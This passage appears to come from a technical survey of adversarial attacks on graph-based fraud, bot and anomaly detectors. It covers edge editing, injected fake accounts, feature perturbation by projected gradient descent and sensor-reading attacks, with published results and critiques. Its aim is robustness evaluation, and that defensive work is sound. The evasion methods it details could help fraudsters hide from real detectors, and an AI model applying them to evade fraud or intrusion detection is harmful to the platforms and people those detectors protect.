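| GAL | Bitcoin-Alpha | 2.0% | 0.72 | 0.65 | 26% |
| GAL | Wikivote | 2.0% | 0.68 | 0.60 | 25% |
| ReFeX | Bitcoin-Alpha | 2.2% | 0.79 | 0.72 | 33% |
| ReFeX | Wikivote | 2.1% | 0.84 | 0.66 | 56% |

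The edits affected ReFeX more, as expected, since it uses the same two features as OddBall. The first few edits caused much of the effect. On Bitcoin-Alpha, changing about five edges (0.2%) lowered GAL's probabilities for the targets by 11%.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. A 26% fall would lower a probability of 0.90 to 0.67, which would still raise an alarm at a threshold of 0.5. The graphs also had no known anomalies, so the researchers labelled the nodes with the highest OddBall scores as anomalous and trained GAL and ReFeX on those labels. Both detectors had learned to imitate OddBall, so it is less surprising that an attack on OddBall also worked on them.

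### Replacing GNN training with a formula

Training a GNN has no formula like the one for a regression line. Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *From Bi-Level to One-Level*, get round this with a surrogate model, a two-layer GCN without nonlinear functions. If $\hat A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix and $X$ holds the node features, then $M = \hat A^2 X$ holds the features after two rounds of averaging. With a squared-error loss, the best weights are

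$$W^* = (M^{\top} D M + \xi I)^{-1} M^{\top} D\, Y$$

where $Y$ holds the labels, $D$ gives the rare anomalies more weight, and the small constant $\xi$ ensures that the inverse exists. The attacker can now follow the effect of an edge through $M$ and $W^*$ to the final scores without any retraining. The shortcut cost little accuracy. On the citation network Cora, the surrogate reached an average AUROC of 0.831 with the formula and 0.830 with ordinary training.

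The researchers planted cliques in citation networks as anomalies, attacked the surrogate with BinarizedAttack, and passed the edited graphs to six GNN detectors that they had not used in the attack. The table gives the AUROC on Cora.

| Detector | No attack | 2–5% of edges changed | 10–15% | 20–25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN with class weights | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Graph attention network with class weights | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
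| FdGars | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| GEM | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Player2vec | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| GraphSMOTE | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

GraphSMOTE, which creates synthetic anomalies to balance the classes before training, was the most robust. Most of the other methods performed close to chance at the largest budget, but that budget was very large, allowing 1,160 to 1,450 edge flips on a graph with 150 anomalies, or eight to ten per anomaly. At budgets below 5%, the drops in performance were mostly small.

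Small differences in this table mean little. The test set held only a tenth of the nodes, including about 15 anomalies, and the surrogate's AUROC on the clean graph ranged from 0.76 to 0.90 depending on the split. The attack was designed to reduce overall accuracy, so false alarms counted as successes too, as they did with BETA.

The 2022 study also extended the OddBall tests to graphs of up to 5,242 nodes. On Bitcoin-Alpha, 94.7% of the edge flips involved a target, even though the attacker could edit any pair of nodes. The researchers therefore tried a version limited to pairs that include a target. With 10 targets among 1,025 nodes, this reduces the choice from about 525,000 pairs to about 10,000. The limited version was twice as fast on the largest graph and somewhat less effective, and it is closer to what a fraudster can do.

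### Detectors based on random walks

The detectors that Lai and colleagues attack imagine a walker who follows random edges and, with probability $\alpha$ at each step, jumps back to a starting point. If $P$ holds the probabilities of moving between nodes and $r$ those of restarting at each node, the share of time $s$ that the walker spends at each node satisfies

$$s = (1-\alpha)Ps + \alpha r$$

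In one version, the walker can restart at any node, and nodes it rarely visits count as anomalous. The other version is for graphs that link two kinds of nodes, such as customers and products, and it counts a node as anomalous if its neighbours are hard to reach from one another.

Each edit changes $P$, so the attacker has to recompute $s$. Lai and colleagues use two methods. One alternates one step of the walk with one step of the attack. The other uses the exact solution, $s = \alpha(I-(1-\alpha)P)^{-1}r$, which takes longer on larger graphs. Both let edges take fractional values and round them at the end.

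Unlike the OddBall studies, this study measures escape directly, as the share of targets outside the top 5% or 10% of anomaly scores. The next table shows results for KDD-99, a set of network connections in which similar connections share an edge. The budget is a percentage of the targets' total degree, and a target escapes if it leaves the top 5%.

| Budget | Random edges | Edges to the highest-degree nodes | Alternating attack | Exact-solution attack |
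|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 15.5% | 24.5% |
| 40% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 60.5% | 62.0% |
| 100% | 8.5% | 4.5% | 77.5% | 87.5% |

Linking to the best-connected nodes, as in one of Bayram and Cordy's attacks, achieved nothing at any budget. The optimised attacks tended to link to nodes with few edges. A walker at such a node has fewer neighbours to move to, so it is more likely to reach the target.

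In the study's most striking result, on a graph of papers and their authors, more than 85% of the targets were outside the top 5% at a budget of 40%. But 56% had been outside it before any edit, so the 85% figure overstates the attacks' effect. With the threshold at the top 10%, no target was outside it at first, and the two attacks moved 26% and 36% of the targets outside it at the same budget.

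Nobody can edit the edges in KDD-99 directly, because they are derived from the connections' features. Lai and colleagues therefore also use the edited graph to guide changes to those features.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In the most extensive recent test, Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim trained detectors on fraud labels, kept them fixed, and attacked each fraudulent node. Their strongest search is greedy but doesn't use gradients. At each step, it calculates the target's exact score after every candidate edit and makes the edit that lowers it most. This is feasible because the detector needs no retraining and the attacker edits only the target's own edges. The search found a lower score than the paper's other attacks for 69% of the sampled targets. Trying all combinations within a small pool of edits improved on it for half of the targets, so the greedy search often misses the best attack.

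Tests on ordinary node classifiers also favour greedy searches. In one comparison over 15 settings in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Nettack, which scores edits one at a time on a simplified network, had an average rank of 1.87, compared with 5.00 for a method that relaxes edges to fractions.

The table shows AUROC before and after the attack in the scenario where edges that reveal identity, such as YelpChi's same-user edges, are easy for the attacker to change. FDCompCN is a network of listed companies, some of which falsified their accounts.

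| Detector | YelpChi | Amazon | FDCompCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-GCN (separate weights for each type of edge) | 0.915 → 0.043 | 0.976 → 0.739 | 0.631 → 0.003 |
| R-GCN trained on attacked graphs | 0.866 → 0.679 | 0.976 → 0.892 | 0.644 → 0.229 |
| GNNGuard-style (gives dissimilar neighbours less weight) | 0.917 → 0.169 | 0.976 → 0.912 | 0.652 → 0.014 |
| BWGNN-style (can keep differences between neighbours) | 0.902 → 0.593 | 0.978 → 0.967 | 0.688 → 0.093 |
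| CARE-GNN (filters out dissimilar neighbours) | 0.846 → 0.773 | 0.974 → 0.967 | 0.697 → 0.026 |
| Neural network without the graph | 0.836 | 0.975 | 0.715 |

After the attack, every GNN in the table did worse than the network that ignored the graph. Across all models, datasets and price scenarios, detectors trained on clean graphs did worse than that network in 58 of 90 cases. CARE-GNN looks the most robust on YelpChi, but the researchers ran their strongest search only against R-GCN and tree-based detectors, so the GNNGuard-style, BWGNN-style and CARE-GNN results may be too favourable.

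The collapse on FDCompCN happens because, for any one type of edge, 70% to 91% of the fraudulent companies have no neighbours, so a single added edge can be enough to hide them. One remedy is a degree gate, which ignores a type of edge for any node that has fewer than a set number of such edges. An attacker who can't add enough edges to reach that number then gains nothing by adding one. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim found that gates helped on only two of the 17 types of edges they tested, and by at most 0.061 in AUROC. Both types were informative and left some of the frauds without neighbours. The advantage disappeared once the attacker could add enough edges to reach the gate's minimum.

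Heijmans and colleagues return to gradients because their laundering attack edits many payments at once. For each payment, the search holds a probability of rewiring it and a probability for every possible new recipient. Their synthetic graphs have about 49,000 payments and 8,192 accounts, so holding all the probabilities at once would require about 400 million values. The search therefore works on a small random block of payments and recipients at a time and regularly replaces the less useful half of the payments. At the end, it draws several complete graphs from the probabilities and keeps the one that does the most damage.

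The task on these synthetic graphs was to recognise 11 patterns, some typical of laundering. Rewiring 10% of all payments lowered the average PR-AUC from 99% to 80%. Detection of loops of five or six payments fell from nearly perfect to below 60%. Some of that drop may not be the detector's fault. Rewiring one payment is enough to break a loop, but the attack's success is measured against the original labels, so a detector that no longer reports a broken loop would be marked wrong.

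Training on attacked graphs raised the average PR-AUC under the same attack to about 88%, with almost no loss on clean graphs. Rewiring only 0.5% of payments during training gave most of the benefit. On the more realistic laundering data, where attackers could reroute only their own illicit payments, the researchers trained with 20% of these payments rewired. When attackers rewired half of them, the detector's performance fell no more than an ordinary detector's did under random rewiring. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports that similar training made intrusion detectors more robust to changes in the graph. But Heijmans and colleagues used the same search method for training and testing, so a different search might find weaknesses that theirs missed.

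All these gradient searches need the weights of the detector or of a surrogate. An outsider who runs fake accounts may see only which of them the site suspends, and frequent probing can itself lead to suspension. *RoBCtrl* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning for this case. It groups the attacker's accounts by influence and budget, and a separate agent for each group adds edges and adjusts its choices based on the detector's responses. The attacker can add edges only from accounts they control, within limits on the number of accounts and edges. Yang and colleagues report that the attack reduced the accuracy of GNN-based bot detectors, but it also creates new accounts with realistic profiles, so the damage doesn't come from edge edits alone.

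## Testing with injected accounts

Creating an account is usually easier than changing someone else's. A node injection attack adds new nodes with chosen features and edges and leaves all existing nodes and edges unchanged. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, 2026) calls this feasible when attackers can create new entities but can't alter past records, as on most review sites. But the new accounts are fake too, so the detector may flag them.

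### How a new account moves the target

In the earlier example, the target and its four neighbours are all at distance 3 from the normal centre, and the alarm radius is 1. An attacker who links to existing accounts is limited to the features honest customers have, but can choose the features of a new account. A new account $a$ units from the centre, on the far side from the target, removes $1+a$ of the 10 units of excess, so a single account at 9 units removes all of it.

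The last column of the table assumes that the target is each new account's only neighbour.

| New accounts | Units beyond the centre | Target's distance afterwards | Each new account's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

The detector misses the target in every row, but it flags the new accounts in the first and last rows. It flags the single account because that account is too extreme, and the ten ordinary accounts because the target supplies half of each one's average. Linking each of the ten to one honest account at the centre would bring them down to 1. The extreme account would need four such links, and a simple check of the features would still find it because its own feature would be 9 units from the centre.

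*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang et al., 2022) proves that the best injection attack on a linear GNN can do at least as much damage as the best edge-editing attack with the same budget. In the proof, the attacker replaces each added edge with a new node linked to both ends, gives the node features that affect the target as the edge did, and then adjusts those features to do more damage. The comparison favours injection because it counts a new node and its two edges as one edit.

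Attackers can't choose every feature of a new account, either. In the charger example, an account opened today has a newness of 1, so linking it to the target would make the target look more suspicious. A feature budget for injection therefore has to specify which feature values a new account can have.

*My Brother Helps Me* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2023) sets such limits in an attack on detectors of social bots, which are automated accounts that pose as people. Each target bot gets one new account, connected by a single edge. The new account has no followers, no text and at most 100 days of activity, compared with an average of 2,128 days in TwiBot-22, a dataset of Twitter users. Depending on the detector, 74% to 94% of the target bots in TwiBot-22 passed as human, and the detectors flagged only 3% to 13% of the new accounts. When the researchers planned the attack with a GCN as the surrogate,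 instead of a model with separate weights for each type of edge, the detectors flagged 67% to 80% of the new accounts, though this varied widely between runs.

The success rates probably overstate what the new accounts achieved. The study does not report the detectors' miss rate before the attack, and 74% to 86% of the target bots still passed as human when the new account started from a copy of the target's own embedding. A copy of a bot should do little to disguise it, so the detectors may have missed many of these bots even without the attack.

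### How MonTi hides a gang

Choi, Kim and Whang (2025), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, tested injection against fraud detectors with an attack called MonTi, which hides several fraudulent nodes at once. They grouped the frauds in three datasets into gangs:

| Dataset | Nodes | Which frauds form a gang |
|---|---|---|
| GossipCop-S | News articles, linked if several users tweeted both | Fake articles that the same user tweeted |
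| YelpChi | Reviews, with all three sets of edges merged | Fake reviews by the same user, or of the same product in the same month |
| LifeIns | Medical insurance claims | Claims grouped with guidance from the insurer's experts |

An injected node is a new article, review or claim. The gangs on GossipCop-S are loosely defined, since someone who tweets two fake articles may not have written either. The gangs also overlap heavily. The 2,438 gangs have at least eight members on average, but there are only 3,898 fake articles, so each fake article belongs to at least five gangs on average.

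MonTi is an evasion attack in which the attacker knows the graph and some of the labels but not the detector, and uses a surrogate model to plan the attack. MonTi first picks up to 128 existing nodes within two steps of the gang as possible neighbours for the new nodes. A transformer, a network that updates each item's vector using the vectors of all the others, then processes the gang members and these candidates together with the new nodes, which start as random vectors.

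The transformer's output determines both the features of each new node and a score for every edge it could have. Most earlier injection attacks generated features and edges one after the other, so the first choice couldn't take the second into account. MonTi gives each new node one edge to a gang member, then assigns the rest of the edge budget to the highest-scoring pairs. Some new nodes can therefore get many edges and others very few, whereas earlier attacks gave every new node the same number.

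During training, MonTi adjusts its own weights to minimise

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \max\left(s_{t}^{\text{fraud}} - s_{t}^{\text{normal}},\ 0\right)$$

where $T$ is the gang and the two values are the surrogate's scores for the two classes. A gang member that already passes as normal adds nothing to this sum, so training concentrates on the members that the surrogate still catches. After training on some gangs, MonTi can attack others without starting again.

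### What the budget allows

Choi and colleagues set a separate budget for each gang. If $B$ is the number of gang members and their direct neighbours together, and $\bar B$ is its average over all gangs, the number of new nodes is

$$N_{\text{new}} = \max\left(\left\lfloor \rho \min(B, \bar B) + \tfrac12 \right\rfloor,\ 1\right)$$

The number of new edges is

$$E_{\text{new}} = N_{\text{new}} \cdot \max\left(\left\lfloor \min(d_T,\ \xi \bar d) + \tfrac12 \right\rfloor,\ 1\right)$$

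where $d_T$ is the average degree of the gang members and $\bar d$ that of all nodes. Adding ½ and rounding down gives the nearest whole number. The setting $\rho$ is 0.05 on GossipCop-S and YelpChi and 0.2 on LifeIns, while $\xi$ is 0.1 on GossipCop-S and 0.5 on the other two.

The number of edges that $\xi = 0.1$ allows depends on how the paper counts edges. It lists 3,865,058 edges and 16,488 nodes for GossipCop-S. If it counts each edge once, the average degree is 469 and new nodes can have up to 47 edges each on average. If it counts each edge once per direction, the average degree is 234 and the limit is 23. The reported budgets average 2,356 edges for 52 new nodes, or about 45 per node, which is possible only if the paper counts each edge once. The same check works for YelpChi, where the limit is 84.

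| | GossipCop-S | YelpChi | LifeIns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average degree in the graph | 469 | 168 | 15 |
| Most edges per new node, on average | 47 | 84 | 7 |
| Average number of new nodes per gang | 52 | 25 | 19 |
| Average number of new edges per gang | 2,356 | 2,120 | 130 |
| Average gang size in the test set | 12 | 5 | 6 |

These budgets are small relative to the graph (about 0.06% of all edges on GossipCop-S) but large for a gang, since the attacker adds three to five new nodes for every member. On YelpChi, a gang of five would have to post 25 more reviews, and about four-fifths of the new edges would have to lead to existing reviews outside the gang, because there aren't enough gang members and new reviews to link to. MonTi also picks these edges one by one, which a real reviewer can't do.

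### Results by detector

Choi and colleagues attacked three detectors designed to detect fraud. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN select which neighbours to aggregate, and GAGA aggregates neighbours in groups based partly on their known labels. The table shows the percentage of gang members that each detector missed. For the last column, the surrogate was another detector of the same kind, trained from a different random start.

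| Dataset | Detector | No attack | MonTi, GCN surrogate | MonTi, same kind of surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop-S | CARE-GNN | 48.0 | 88.4 | 90.2 |
| GossipCop-S | PC-GNN | 55.6 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| GossipCop-S | GAGA | 21.7 | 41.3 | 46.9 |
| YelpChi | CARE-GNN | 29.8 | 55.6 | 31.9 |
| YelpChi | PC-GNN | 59.1 | 94.2 | 69.9 |
| YelpChi | GAGA | 28.0 | 29.6 | 37.7 |
| LifeIns | CARE-GNN | 16.4 | 18.6 | 26.8 |
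| LifeIns | PC-GNN | 16.2 | 19.8 | 20.6 |
| LifeIns | GAGA | 15.7 | 27.3 | 35.0 |

The detectors already missed many frauds before the attack, so the final miss rates alone exaggerate its effect. On GossipCop-S with the GCN surrogate, the attack hid, on net, about 78% of the gang members CARE-GNN had caught, 76% of those PC-GNN had caught, and 25% of those GAGA had caught. The strongest earlier attack, G-NIA, raised the miss rates there only to 61%, 66% and 26%, respectively.

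With the same surrogate, the attack barely worked against GAGA on YelpChi or CARE-GNN on LifeIns, where it hid only 2% to 3% of the frauds that the detector had caught. Under the same rules, MonTi raised the miss rate on LifeIns from 28% to 99% for an ordinary GCN and from 17% to 100% for a graph attention network, so too small a budget doesn't explain the CARE-GNN result. Choi and colleagues point out that the features on LifeIns are discrete, which leaves an attacker fewer options, and that GAGA treats injected nodes as unlabelled neighbours, which limits their influence.

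Low miss rates here may also mean that the search failed. On YelpChi, planning the attack on a GCN, a poor detector (AUROC 0.58), worked much better against CARE-GNN and PC-GNN than planning it on the same kind of detector as the target. An attacker with a copy of CARE-GNN could also have trained a GCN, so the 31.9% in the last column understates what that attacker could do. An evaluator should try several surrogates and report results for the one that does the most damage.

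An operator who watches overall accuracy wouldn't notice the attack. The error rate on nodes outside the gang changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in every test with the GCN surrogate.

### Gang size and random choices

Larger gangs were much easier to hide on GossipCop-S. In the next table, size is $B$, the number of gang members and direct neighbours. Each cell gives the miss rate before and after the attack.

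| Size | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 48.0 → 58.7 | 54.5 → 61.6 | 16.4 → 28.0 |
| 11 to 1,000 | 51.3 → 83.4 | 58.4 → 86.4 | 11.6 → 28.0 |
| Over 1,000 | 55.0 → 98.7 | 61.4 → 98.2 | 28.7 → 56.1 |

Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that large gangs are especially dangerous, but the budget also grows with $B$. By their formula, a gang in the first row gets a single new node with at most nine edges, and one in the last row gets at least 50 new nodes. The table can't show whether size would matter if the budgets were equal.

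Their ablations, which replace one part of the attack at a time, show how much of the damage needs any optimisation.

| Version of the attack on GossipCop-S | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 48.0 | 55.6 | 21.7 |
| Features copied from random existing nodes | 78.2 | 77.8 | 25.7 |
| Random edges | 79.6 | 81.4 | 39.3 |
| Same number of edges for every new node | 87.3 | 88.7 | 42.2 |
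| Full attack | 88.8 | 89.9 | 43.7 |

Copied features achieved almost three-quarters of the full attack's effect against CARE-GNN, but less than a fifth against GAGA. Random edges achieved more than three-quarters of the effect against CARE-GNN. Adaptive allocation of edges, one of MonTi's main innovations, added at most 1.5 percentage points. A tester without the resources to build MonTi could therefore learn a lot about detectors like CARE-GNN by injecting nodes with copied features, but might wrongly conclude that GAGA is safe.

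### Whether the injected nodes stand out

Choi and colleagues didn't measure how many of the injected nodes the detectors flagged. Some alarms are likely even if the new nodes look normal. At a threshold that flags 5% of honest nodes, 52 normal-looking injected nodes would trigger 2.6 alarms on average, and the chance of no alarm would be about 7% if the alarms were independent. An operator who removes the flagged nodes and rescores their neighbours may uncover part of the gang, unless the attacker has added spare nodes.

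Optimised features tend to make the problem worse. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that the features which do the most damage make an injected node increasingly unlike its target. A defender can therefore weaken the attack by deleting edges between very dissimilar nodes. They responded by changing the attacker's objective to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}} - \lambda\, C$$

where the attacker minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ to cause errors, $C$ is the average similarity between the injected nodes and their neighbours, and $\lambda$ sets how much similarity matters. They call this the harmonious adversarial objective (HAO).

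*Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs* (Tao, Cao and colleagues, 2022) showed that making injected nodes similar to their neighbours wasn't enough to hide them from detectors. The attacks targeted a GNN that sorts Amazon products into categories. Without a defence, the G-NIA attack made the GNN misclassify about 99% of its targets. But five standard outlier detectors found 98% of the injected nodes on average, and still found 91% when the attack used HAO, a method for increasing this similarity. Once the detectors had removed the nodes they found, G-NIA without HAO caused no more misclassification than no attack.

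The injected nodes were easy to find even though the attack kept each feature within the range of real values. Their average distance from the most similar real product was 23.4, compared with 0.7 for real products. MonTi also keeps each numerical feature between the lowest and highest values in the graph, so its new nodes could likewise have combinations of features that no real node has.

Tao and colleagues' solution, CANA, trains the attack against an opponent. A second network, the discriminator, looks at a node together with everything within two steps of it and learns to tell injected nodes from real ones. The attacker's loss is

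$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{camouflage}} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{diversity}}$$

The second term falls as the injected nodes fool the discriminator, and the third falls as they become less alike. Without the third term, the attack could produce thousands of near-identical nodes, which would look suspicious as a group.

The table shows the percentage of target nodes that the GNN misclassified after the outlier detectors removed suspected injections. Each range covers the five detectors.

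| Attack | Amazon products | Reddit posts | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25–26 | 9 | 30 |
| G-NIA | 21–25 | 8 | 28–30 |
| G-NIA with HAO | 24–32 | 8–9 | 32–35 |
| G-NIA with CANA | 55–57 | 45–51 | 33–35 |

CANA restored much of the attack's effect on the first two datasets but added almost nothing to HAO on the third. A node that closely resembles real ones has less power to mislead the GNN, and raising $\alpha$ too far weakened the attack. Tao and colleagues suggest that an attacker first inject 1% of the planned nodes without camouflage and use CANA only if those fail.

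The test favored the attacker, who could add up to as many new nodes as there were targets, or 20% of the number in the original graph. The results show that adversarial training can hide injected nodes from outlier detectors. Because the targets were ordinary products, posts and papers, the results don't show how well it would hide a fraudster's new accounts.

### What followed CANA

Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2025) object in *JANUS* that CANA checks only each node's surroundings, so many new nodes that each look normal could still form an odd pattern together. Their attack keeps each new node's features close to those of well-connected real nodes near the target, and trains the new structures to follow patterns found in the whole graph. They tested it on Amazon products with an isolation forest, which looks for points that a few random splits can separate from the rest. The forest detected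 the new nodes with an AUROC of 0.48, no better than chance, compared with 0.90 for an earlier attack with HAO. They don't give the figure for CANA.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attacks against GNNGuard, a defence that gives less weight to dissimilar neighbours. On Amazon products, JANUS caused 93% of targets to be misclassified, while another injection attack, TDGIA, caused 84% when combined with CANA. Tao and colleagues had reported only 31% for TDGIA with CANA, using the same defence and the same number of injected nodes. One difference is that Zhang and colleagues allowed seven edges per new node instead of three. Published success rates for injection attacks are therefore hard to compare unless the studies use the same limits on nodes and edges.

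An attacker can use real accounts instead of inventing features. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) tested attacks that add existing users with their features unchanged. In every attacked graph, neighbours were at least as similar as those in the training data, so a check for dissimilar neighbours would have missed the attacks.

Lan and Yuan's 2026 attack, TIRBA, needs only one new node and one edge per target. The attacker can query the model's output scores but can't see its weights. TIRBA moves the new node's features towards the average of the class the model scores second highest, which for a fraud detector would be the normal class. On the citation network Cora, it raised a GCN's error rate from 20% to 64%. Larger attack budgets helped at first, but the gains levelled off. Lan and Yuan tested only citation networks and leave stealthier versions to future work.

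### From features to real content

Most of these attacks output a list of numbers, but a fraudster has to post an actual review or article. MonTi, for example, produces 768 numbers for each fake article on GossipCop-S and has no step that turns them into an article with those features.

*Intruding with Words* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the attack weakens when the attacker must inject text instead of vectors. On Cora, injecting the most damaging vectors directly reduced a GCN's accuracy from 87% to 31%. When the researchers turned the vectors into text and the GCN processed that text, accuracy fell no lower than 66%, and the text was incoherent. Misleading but readable papers written by GPT-3.5 left accuracy at 81% or more.

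Later attacks also generate the text. *Navigating the Black Box* (2025) uses language models to write it and plans the attack using a surrogate model trained on a small set of labelled nodes. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025) is a poisoning attack on GNNs that get their features from a language model. It injects nodes with realistic text and connections, and does not use gradients. For a review site, the equivalent test is to write the new reviews, compute their features with the site's software, and rescore the target and every new account.

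## Testing with changed features

A fraudster can edit the profile of an existing account or change how they use it instead of opening new accounts. To test this, an evaluator changes the features of existing nodes without adding edges. New edges appear only if the detector computes edges from features.

### The target's own features or its neighbours'

Zügner and colleagues call an attack direct if it changes the target node itself, and an influencer attack if it changes only other nodes. Which type has a larger effect depends on how the GNN weights the target and the other nodes.

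Plain averaging gives every vector equal weight. In the earlier example, the target and its four neighbours are at distance 3, and hiding the target takes a total shift of 10 units. If no account can shift its feature by more than 2 units, the attacker must control all five accounts. If the network instead gives a node's own feature a fixed weight of ½, changing the target has as much effect as changing all four neighbours by the same amount.

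In a GCN, a neighbour's features can affect a target more than the target's own features do. If a target has 49 neighbours, its own feature has a weight of 1/50, while the feature of a neighbour with no other edges has a weight of $1/\sqrt{2 \cdot 50}$, or 1/10. Changing that neighbour's feature by one unit therefore has five times the effect of making the same change to the target's.

Fraudsters usually find direct changes easier because they own the target account. Influencer attacks, which change the target's neighbours instead, are useful when the fraud depends on the target's features, and one changed neighbour can help several targets. Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, compare choosing nodes to picking the few people who will spread a message furthest. Their attack needs neither the model's weights nor its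 predictions. *GAIM* (2024) trains a surrogate model, tries feature changes on each candidate node, and ranks the candidates by how much they change their neighbours' predictions. Both attacks aim to cause many errors rather than hide particular nodes, so a camouflage test should instead rank nodes by their effect on the chosen targets.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard search for feature changes is projected gradient descent (PGD). In an L∞ ball, where each feature may move by at most $\varepsilon$, it works as follows:

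1. Start from the real features or from a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient, which shows whether raising each feature slightly would raise or lower the anomaly score.
3. Move every feature by a fixed step in the direction that lowers the score.
4. If a feature has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, or off its scale, set it to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
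5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the features with the lowest score.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the step is 0.04, and the score falls when the first and third features fall and the second rises.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| After one step | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| After two steps | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| After three steps | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

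The second feature stops at the end of its scale, and the others stop at the limit set by $\varepsilon$.

An L∞ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ limits each feature separately, so an attack can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$, and the small effects add up. If a detector uses 500 readings, and each unit of change in one reading lowers the score by 0.02, shifting all of them by 0.1 lowers the score by 1. A search that starts at a random point needs enough steps to cross the whole ball, so the number of steps times the step size should be at least $2\varepsilon$.

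Bayram and Cordy ran 50 steps of PGD against their own detector, which checks whether a node's features agree with its neighbourhood context. On the Ethereum graph, AUROC was 0.90 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 0.66 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. On Reddit, it was 0.42 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 0.07 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. However, the detector was close to chance on Reddit's real offenders even without an attack.

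The paper's search could change the neighbourhood context as freely as the node's own features, although its main threat model rules this out. An average Reddit account has 15 neighbours, so an attacker who controls one of them would have to shift that neighbour's features by 1.5 to move the context by 0.1. The results therefore overstate what an attacker could do by changing features alone. A search that held the context fixed would show how much damage an attacker can do by changing only the target's own features.

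### Setting a limit for each feature

A single $\varepsilon$ makes sense only if all features have comparable scales. In raw units, 0.1 would mean a tenth of a day of account age and a tenth of a star in the average rating. Researchers therefore often rescale every feature so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, but then the limit depends on outliers. If one account has 20,000 reviews, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 lets any account add 2,000. It's safer to give each feature $j$ its own limit, $|x'_j - x_j| \le \varepsilon_j$, in its original unit, and to treat features that aren't continuous separately.

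| Kind of feature | Example | Suitable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Time of day when the account posts | A range around the current value |
| Yes or no | Whether the profile has a photo | A maximum number of such features changed |
| Count | Number of reviews | Whole numbers, from the current count to what the attacker can add |
| Result of conduct | Average star rating | Whatever the changed conduct produces |
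| Fixed | Date the account opened | No change |

PGD handles yes-or-no features badly. If it moves a 0 to 0.1, rounding the value at the end undoes the change, and leaving it unrounded gives the account a value that no real account can have.

*Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025) builds some of these limits into an attack that plants a hidden trigger in a model. The attack keeps changed features between the lowest and highest values of the nodes it modifies, rounds features that must be whole numbers, and limits how much the features differ overall from the originals. These rules still allow impossible combinations, such as an account with no reviews and an average rating of 4.

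### BETA and the sensor that the attacker can't touch

BETA, the attack on a guarded sensor, has the most detailed results of any influencer attack on anomaly detectors. Xaviar and Ardakanian (2025) tested it against two detectors, GDN and TopoGDN, in *Budgeted Adversarial Attack against Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks*.

GDN learns which sensors have related readings, connects them in a graph, and predicts each sensor's next reading from recent data. The anomaly score is the gap between the actual and predicted readings, scaled by the usual size of that gap. TopoGDN also uses patterns at several time scales and the shape of the graph.

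BETA changes the detector's prediction. Suppose a tank-level sensor reads 0.9 when the detector predicts 0.4, a gap of 0.5. If altered readings elsewhere raise the prediction to 0.8, the gap falls to 0.1 and the detector no longer flags the anomaly. Moving the prediction away from a correct reading raises a false alarm.

After training the surrogate, the attacker uses GAFExplainer to find the edges that most influence its decision about the target. The sensors at the ends of these edges become candidates for alteration. If there are too many, BETA keeps those with the highest eigenvector centrality, a measure that ranks a sensor highly when its neighbours also rank highly. PGD then alters the chosen sensors' recent readings by at most 0.1 each. The attacker delays the hacked sensors' transmissions until the other readings have arrived, which leaves time to calculate the changes.

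The researchers used three datasets:

- SJVAir has 41 air-quality sensors in Fresno, California. Its anomalies are bursts of artificial noise, and they make up 25% of the test data.
- SWaT has 51 sensors and actuators in a water treatment testbed, with 12% anomalies.
- WADI has 127 nodes in a water distribution testbed, with 6% anomalies.

The table shows results before and after BETA with five sensors. The last column is the share of correct decisions about the target.

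| Detector | Dataset | F1 | PR-AUC | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | SJVAir | 0.98 → 0.28 | 0.83 → 0.44 | 86% → 30% |
| GDN | SWaT | 0.85 → 0.38 | 0.91 → 0.51 | 84% → 43% |
| GDN | WADI | 0.79 → 0.45 | 0.78 → 0.41 | 90% → 68% |
| TopoGDN | SJVAir | 0.85 → 0.55 | 0.92 → 0.46 | 88% → 45% |
| TopoGDN | SWaT | 0.88 → 0.44 | 0.89 → 0.59 | 89% → 64% |
| TopoGDN | WADI | 0.90 → 0.56 | 0.92 → 0.62 | 99% → 74% |

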